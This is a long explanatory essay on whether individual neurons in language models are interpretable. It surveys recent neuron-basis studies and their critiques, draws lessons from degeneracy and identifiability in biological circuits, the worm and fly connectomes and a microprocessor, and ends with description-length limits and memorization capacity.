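One example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now says the neuron was responding to a V shape that the two share. Another was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would read. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit they published, and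 he knows of none from anyone else.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed especially hard to understand, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

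He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the most telling experiment in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. If superposition were the cause, networks with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Instead, the small networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that superposition did not cause the mixed neurons in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of a photograph.

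Cammarata proposes that most apparently polysemantic neurons in language models come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each an extension of the last. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

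His main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

As Cammarata says, the 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how one counts. It changes with how much weak activity one includes and what one regards as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of that neuron's activity seemed unrelated but turned out to occur just before the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it looked only at preceding text. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without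 a number.

Counting by poles also makes networks look cleaner than counting by neurons would, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles. A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so testing the claim that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts requires a strict definition of "related". The change from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

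The essay drew wide attention immediately. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was among those who praised it, and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Altman was not a disinterested reader, because OpenAI had been discussing possibly acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, and he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

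### Tests on language models

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this kind of model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

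For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. So the model's prediction for each token depends mostly on the small share of neurons that are most strongly active.

A small rise in loss can accompany a real fall in ability. Bushnaq made this point about sparse autoencoders, which might miss half or more of a model's features yet raise its loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Zeroing neurons could similarly damage skills the model rarely uses.

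Next the researchers traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped firings that worked in similar ways and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that even these have only a few modes, which a short description can cover.

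They then tested whether such descriptions are accurate. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it in plain English. Given only the description, another model could distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, even the inaccurate description "American states" would distinguish most of them from random text.

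A harder test was to predict the neuron's activity token by token when it was strongly active. The researchers replaced the real activity with the predicted activity and measured how much better the model performed than with the neuron switched off. The predictions restored 73 per cent of the lost performance that could be restored. A model also used the descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is the most persuasive, because descriptions that merely summarised their source examples would be unlikely to produce such texts.

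Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, took a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking mainly at what a neuron contributes to the model's output and less at what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to a running total that passes through the model. A neuron can therefore fire in very different situations and still do the same thing in all of them.

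One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output the word "John", although its inputs look as unrelated as those of the cat-and-car neuron. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

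Shone and Dunlap used this approach to re-examine three reasons that researchers had given for abandoning neurons:

- **A single neuron fires on unrelated inputs.** In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- **The code changes from layer to layer**, so that the same output might mean different things in different places. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them.
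- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** This is true, and it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The 1 per cent is a share of the times neurons fire, so subtracting it from 100 does not give a figure comparable to Cammarata's 90 per cent. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron contributes. It estimates how activity in the middle of a model affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy positions can corrupt this average. They tried to fix the problem in an improved version.

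*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the J-lens performed worse than an older, simpler method at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The lens may work better on newer models. Shone and Dunlap also checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off, so their evidence does not come only from the lens. A companion post on safety applications suggests that neurons can also help auditors find hidden behaviours.

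### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of them "dense" models, which use all their neurons on every token. It took Goodfire's 2.9 per cent as the largest acceptable rise in loss and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it.

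Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token. The other dense families show the same trend much less strongly.

| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
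| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model Goodfire tested has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire left it alone. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the proportion of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the proportion needed to 12 per cent.

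The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since an expert that receives only certain kinds of token can hardly respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

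The existing study shows that an explanation of how a model handles a single token may have to mention a very large number of neurons, and that this number rises as models grow. However, larger models predict text better to begin with, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is a stricter limit for them in absolute terms. None of this shows that individual neurons are polysemantic, because a model could need 286,000 neurons at once even if each had a single clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90 per cent figure.

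Other specialists thought the essay's importance had been exaggerated. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how top models work and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

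Potts's first criticism applied better in October than after the November papers, which reported repeatable experiments. His second criticism still applies. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Clear parts and an unclear whole

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because a person can know what every neuron responds to and still understand very little of how the neurons work together.

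Suppose one neuron in a model detects threats perfectly and another detects quotations perfectly. A moderation system built on the model might react to threats only outside quotations, react to every threat, or ignore both. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two such detectors, and knowing what each neuron detects doesn't tell us which one the system uses. For ten detectors, there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules. The actual rule depends on the weights that connect the detectors to later neurons. Researchers can inspect those weights, and could probably work out the rule for two detectors in minutes. But 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Most of those pairs surely don't interact in any important way, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do.

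Many systems in ordinary computing are hard to understand as a whole even though each part is clear. Every instruction in Turing's 1,000-unit program had an exact published meaning. Thompson and Layzell knew the logical function of every cell in the tone circuit but still could not fully explain how it worked. In Simon's terms, knowing the parts is nearly enough to understand the whole only if they interact weakly.

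For narrow tasks, researchers can already trace some of the interactions between neurons. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on whether the model chose the singular or plural verb, left the top ones unchanged, and fixed all the others at their average activity. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference, so the other neurons could not reproduce it on their own.

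These circuits were about as small as those made from the features of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders, partly because those comparisons used each layer's output after its neurons' signals had been added together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Measuring there makes sense because each neuron applies its own cut-off to its own total. If the network did its computing at that point, turning the arrows in the two-neuron example would no longer be harmless.

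On a two-step task, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step, the state. Altering these neurons changed the model's answer. This is progress in explaining how parts produce behaviour. But the agreement test fixed only neurons, while the model's attention components, which move information between words, worked as usual. The test also involved choosing between "is" and "are", which is a tiny part of what a language model does.

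If single neurons turn out to be interpretable, trained networks would be easier to understand from their structure, but some difficulties would remain. Researchers could describe a network's parts in words and test those descriptions by experiment, without first building an imperfect copy of the network. Repairs would still be difficult when a fact or skill is spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually are. Guaranteeing a network's behavior would be even harder, because a guarantee has to cover rare combinations of neurons, including the weak activity that Goodfire's experiment set to zero.

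Rare combinations are most likely to matter on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and would like to see the same methods tried on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). testingthewaters also proposes that any explanation of a model's behaviour should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt, a standard that a correct label for every neuron could still fail to meet.

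## Why a complete wiring diagram does not settle function

A full record of a system's parts and connections can leave important questions about its function unanswered. Researchers have such a record for any neural network whose weights they hold, for some old computer chips and, less completely, for a few small animals, and in each case such questions stayed open. One difficulty is that very different structures can produce the same behaviour. Another is that many explanations can fit a single structure.

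### Different structures with the same behaviour

Biologists call the first difficulty degeneracy. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* defines it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and distinguishes it from redundancy, in which identical elements share a function. The genetic code is degenerate because different triplets of DNA letters can stand for the same amino acid.

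The pyloric network is a small group of neurons in crustaceans that fire one after another in a repeating rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, each with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with widely different settings could produce virtually indistinguishable activity, so a biologist who records a normal rhythm cannot work back to the strength of a particular synapse. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes evolved models that all had to match the timing of the real rhythm. Across these models, seven of the 15 adjustable parameters still spanned more than 94 per cent of the range allowed.

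Circuits with different parameters can produce the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this degeneracy arises because a circuit has far more parameters than its output has independent features. Circuits that behave identically when undisturbed can still react differently to interference. For example, injecting current into a rhythmic network shifts its timing by an amount that can be used to infer how strongly particular neurons are connected. Degeneracy is therefore less of a problem when researchers can experiment on a circuit instead of only observing it.

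Neural networks can also learn the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, and these networks learned to add on a 59-hour clock. Most of them placed the numbers around a circle, but they used the circle in different ways to compute the answer.

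Some networks used a method called the Clock, which works by adding angles. Other researchers had already decoded it in a similar network. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, or one full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

Other networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. So do the midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 12 and 1, which also add to 1. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some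 pairs come close. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it a single circle, and 91 per cent with three.

A network using the Pizza method should give a weaker signal for the correct answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, while one using the Clock method should not. In the network just described, with one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. That network's simplified design made it hard to multiply two signals, as the Clock method requires. A standard transformer behaved like the Clock. Both networks gave correct answers when intact, so testing only their answers would not have distinguished them.

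Whether these count as two algorithms depends on how much detail one includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a Pizza network and a Clock network and found that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each cluster of neurons in the networks responds most strongly to a set of evenly spaced numbers. One cluster in the Pizza network responded to numbers about four apart. A single cluster therefore leaves several candidates, and combining the clusters narrows them to one answer.

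Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar split in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience. When the task was more complex, the networks' patterns of activity over time were more alike, but their weights were less alike. This bears on the universality hypothesis, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe as the idea that similar features and circuits recur across models. If it is true, researchers could apply what they learn from small models to large ones. These results suggest that a general procedure may carry over even when its implementation does not.

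### One network, 45,000 explanations

The second difficulty is identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available observations could determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for explaining a neural network leave only one possible explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

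The main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which computes XOR. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation of the network has to state which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

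They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

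In a network this small, anyone could write down exactly what each neuron computes. The ambiguity arises when researchers summarise that arithmetic as logic gates, which discards most of the numbers. Also, a circuit that can compute XOR by itself is not necessarily the one the full network relies on. Stricter rules would probably eliminate many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out.

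Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so having both causes no trouble. Two explanations of a network would be a problem if they agreed on every input anyone had tried but disagreed on a new one. Whether large language models have the same problem is unknown, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

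### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported spots in the salmon's brain whose signals tracked the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about neural networks. Most of the popular methods, including maps of which parts of an image mattered, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own example, researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, then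 told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

A probe can predict sentiment from a random network's activity because the network scrambles its input without destroying it. The activity still depends on which words were in the sentence, and a word like "wonderful" is good evidence of a positive review. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

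Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of the same models. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially when the models were large. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word's numerical code changed every time the word appeared.

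However, features from the random models were simpler. They tended to respond to one word or word fragment, even in later layers, where features in the trained models were less tied to single words. An explanation such as "responds to the word Tuesday" may be accurate for a random network, so a high score for such explanations is not evidence that researchers have found something the model learned.

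*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same method to a randomised copy of the network and measuring how far the trained network's result exceeds the copy's. For probes, this check removed some false findings and made others look much weaker. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network to find out where a result arises, or use a copy saved partway through training to find out when. Neuroscientists have no equivalent check because they cannot make a copy of a brain with its synapses shuffled.

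The paper calls this check "a low bar" and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and would then report how uncertain it is. This would make competing claims easier to compare, but it would not by itself solve the XOR problem, where thousands of explanations fit a network that really has learned something. If this happens because many explanations fit the same data, the paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation. If it happens because the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, the paper recommends more targeted experiments.

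### A computer chip studied like a brain

The opaque systems in this section so far have been trained, evolved or random. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined a designed system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The 6502 powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip powered the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, so they could simulate the chip exactly.

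Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as an animal's behaviours. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience, hoping to arrive at the kind of account students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small stores) to an arithmetic unit built from adders, which are made of logic gates.

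| Method | What it found | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing the wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections, such as those that hold a stored value | How the groups work together to carry out instructions |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 transistors whose loss did no harm and 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games; some others stopped only one game | What any of these transistors does |
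| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship to brightness | That they have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Measuring correlations between transistors | Weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across larger groups | What the transistors compute |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | That the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
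| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarising all activity as a few underlying signals | The chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

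The removal experiment produced the most misleading result. A transistor whose loss stops only *Donkey Kong* might be part of an adder that the game happens to need while starting up, but the result makes it look specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. AI researchers can often arrange something similar, as Arora and colleagues did when they tested a language model only on subject-verb agreement.

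The wiring map, together with the known behaviour of a transistor, was enough to run the games, and textbooks contained a satisfactory explanation of the chip. The methods still could not get from the data to that explanation. So when the same methods fail on a brain or a neural network, the cause may be the methods rather than the lack of a designer. Two of the methods that failed on the chip, ablation and labelling a part by what its activity correlates with, are common in research on neural networks.

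Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive. Someone who knew about binary arithmetic could have guessed that the chip contained an adder and designed an experiment to find it. That approach works because the chip does contain an adder, but researchers do not know in advance whether a trained network contains any component so clearly defined.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

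The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a map of its nervous system based on electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral nerve cord. According to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, even the completed map does not let anyone predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

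Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the rest. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the tested pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The test was strict, and many of the remaining pairs gave results too uncertain to classify.

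The wiring map helped somewhat to predict these results. Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to show a reliable response, and the chance fell as the shortest path between the neurons grew longer. To make finer predictions, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using connection strengths based on the map and signs (whether each connection excites or inhibits) estimated from gene activity. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

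Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Many directly connected pairs showed no signalling, and some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. The R² between predicted and measured responses, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, so the predictions were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair. Randi and colleagues then fitted the connections' strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but was still poor.

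Part of the reason is that the worm's neurons also communicate without wires, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The wiring map matched the signals in the mutants somewhat better than those in normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms had a signal that the mutants lacked. One neuron, called RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it made many other neurons respond.

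These measurements have some limitations. The engineered worms were sluggish even before the researchers immobilised them, and a neuron's response often varied from one trial to the next. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and voltage that may be wrong, but the findings that some directly wired pairs showed no signalling and that responses to RID were strong do not depend on it.

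The worm's wiring diagram was therefore an incomplete description of its structure. It left out the strength and sign of many connections, and all the drifting molecules. The logic diagram of Thompson's tone circuit similarly left out physical effects. A neural network running as software has no such hidden channels, and its weights give the strength and sign of every connection exactly. The worm is a good reason to doubt wiring maps of brains, but much weaker evidence about AI. The XOR experiment is more relevant to AI because the researchers knew everything about the structure.

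### What wiring can predict in the fly

Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of 45,669 neurons from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the wiring map, and used studies of gene activity to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They did not know how quickly each type of neuron reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. By assuming that neurons of the same type are alike, they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They set these numbers by training the model to detect motion in video, without recordings from real flies.

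They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best-performing ones with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Together, the ten correctly predicted the preference of all 32 neuron types known to prefer either brightening or darkening, and correctly identified two families of neurons, T4 and T5, as detecting the direction of motion.

The models needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for light and dark well, but predicted preferences for direction badly. Models trained on the task but given only the connections between types of neuron, without the detailed wiring, predicted poorly.

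The wiring and the task together did not determine a single mechanism. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 models it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in a third group it had no preference. All three groups performed the task about equally well, with average errors of 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36. Knowing T4c's real preference from experiments was alone enough to choose between them, and the models that matched it also had the correct responses in two types of neuron that feed into T4c. Méloux and colleagues had no comparable way to choose between their explanations of XOR.

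Lappalainen and colleagues think they succeeded partly because the wiring was sparse, which left fewer connection strengths to guess. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by rebuilding each network from its wiring and its task. The correlation between neuron activity in the rebuilt and original networks was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

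*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler model that covers nearly the whole fly brain. The researchers simulated about 127,000 neurons from their wiring and the chemical signal each was predicted to release. They adjusted one number, the strength of a synapse, and did no training. Activating the neurons that taste sugar also activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron became active in only one of 100 simulations.

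The researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent were correct. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because many of the predictions were that activating a type of neuron would do nothing. In the largest test, 14 of the 106 neuron types made flies extend the proboscis when activated, so predicting "nothing" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate. The model was about 95 per cent accurate on this test and 84 per cent accurate on the rest. The best evidence for the model is a prediction that surprised the researchers. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to food, but in the simulation the group suppressed feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed this.

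The model did badly on neurons that inhibit others, because its simulated neurons are all silent until excited, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed for a neuron that probably communicates through drifting molecules, as many neurons in the worm do.

The fly and worm results do not really conflict. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits whose inputs and outputs they already knew. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, regardless of each pair's function. Drifting molecules may also matter more in an animal as small as the worm.

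Without measurements of activity, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same wiring diagram. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, some analysts found that short paths link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals travel easily across all of it. The paper's own model of how activity spreads suggests instead that small groups of neurons work largely independently. Deciding between these views will require experiments that stimulate neurons and measure how far the effects travel.

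The fly models try to predict neural activity. Researchers who study an artificial neural network can already record its activity, but they rarely know what task a particular circuit performs. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that their fly circuit detects motion, and they could use that knowledge to train and check their model.

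## How long a faithful explanation has to be

The argument that structure is not enough rests partly on the premise that trained systems are too large for anyone to read through. A short, accurate summary would avoid this problem. There are mathematical limits on how short an accurate summary can be, and measurements of real networks roughly show how much those limits matter.

### Why most strings have no short description

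The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a fixed language. A computer stores a network's weights as a string of 0s and 1s, so a programming language is a natural choice. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print them, and so do the first million binary digits of pi, although they look random. For a million coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string of results. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between the two.

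Counting shows that most strings are like the coin flips. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, and only 2<sup>n−10</sup> − 1 of them are shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in a million by a program more than 20 bits shorter.

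Training fits a network's weights to data full of regularities, so they are not typical strings. The count therefore doesn't show that any particular network lacks a short description, and nobody can prove that a large network lacks one.

### What nobody can prove about a particular string

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For every such system that proves no falsehoods, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, even though all but a finite number of strings do.

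The proof resembles the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that itself has fewer than sixty letters. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and print that string. The program would have to contain the system's rules, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number L. If L is 20,000, writing it down takes only 15 bits, so the whole program is about 10,015 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

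By Chaitin's theorem, any consistent formal system has a limit L, and the system can't prove that any particular string needs a description longer than L bits. For the usual axioms of mathematics, L is far smaller than the trillions of bits in a large language model's weights. So even if a model has no short description, no one can prove that from those axioms, whereas anyone who finds one can demonstrate it by running it and checking that it reproduces the weights. The theorem doesn't stop anyone from understanding the model. It also doesn't help anyone find a short description, and the search may be impossibly slow.

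The theorem means that nobody can prove a particular long sequence of coin flips is incompressible, but the count shows that it almost certainly is. Researchers use this near-certainty to measure how much a network can store.

### Two bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured how much a model had stored by how much it helped to compress the sequences. A token chosen at random from a list of 1,024 normally takes 10 bits to record. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, recording it takes only 1 bit, so the other 9 must be stored in the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights). As the researchers added data, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6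 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models store. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with random details such as birth dates, universities and employers, and varied the wording so that the model gained little from memorising sentences. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a degree subject was one of 100, or less than 7 bits. The models stored about 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

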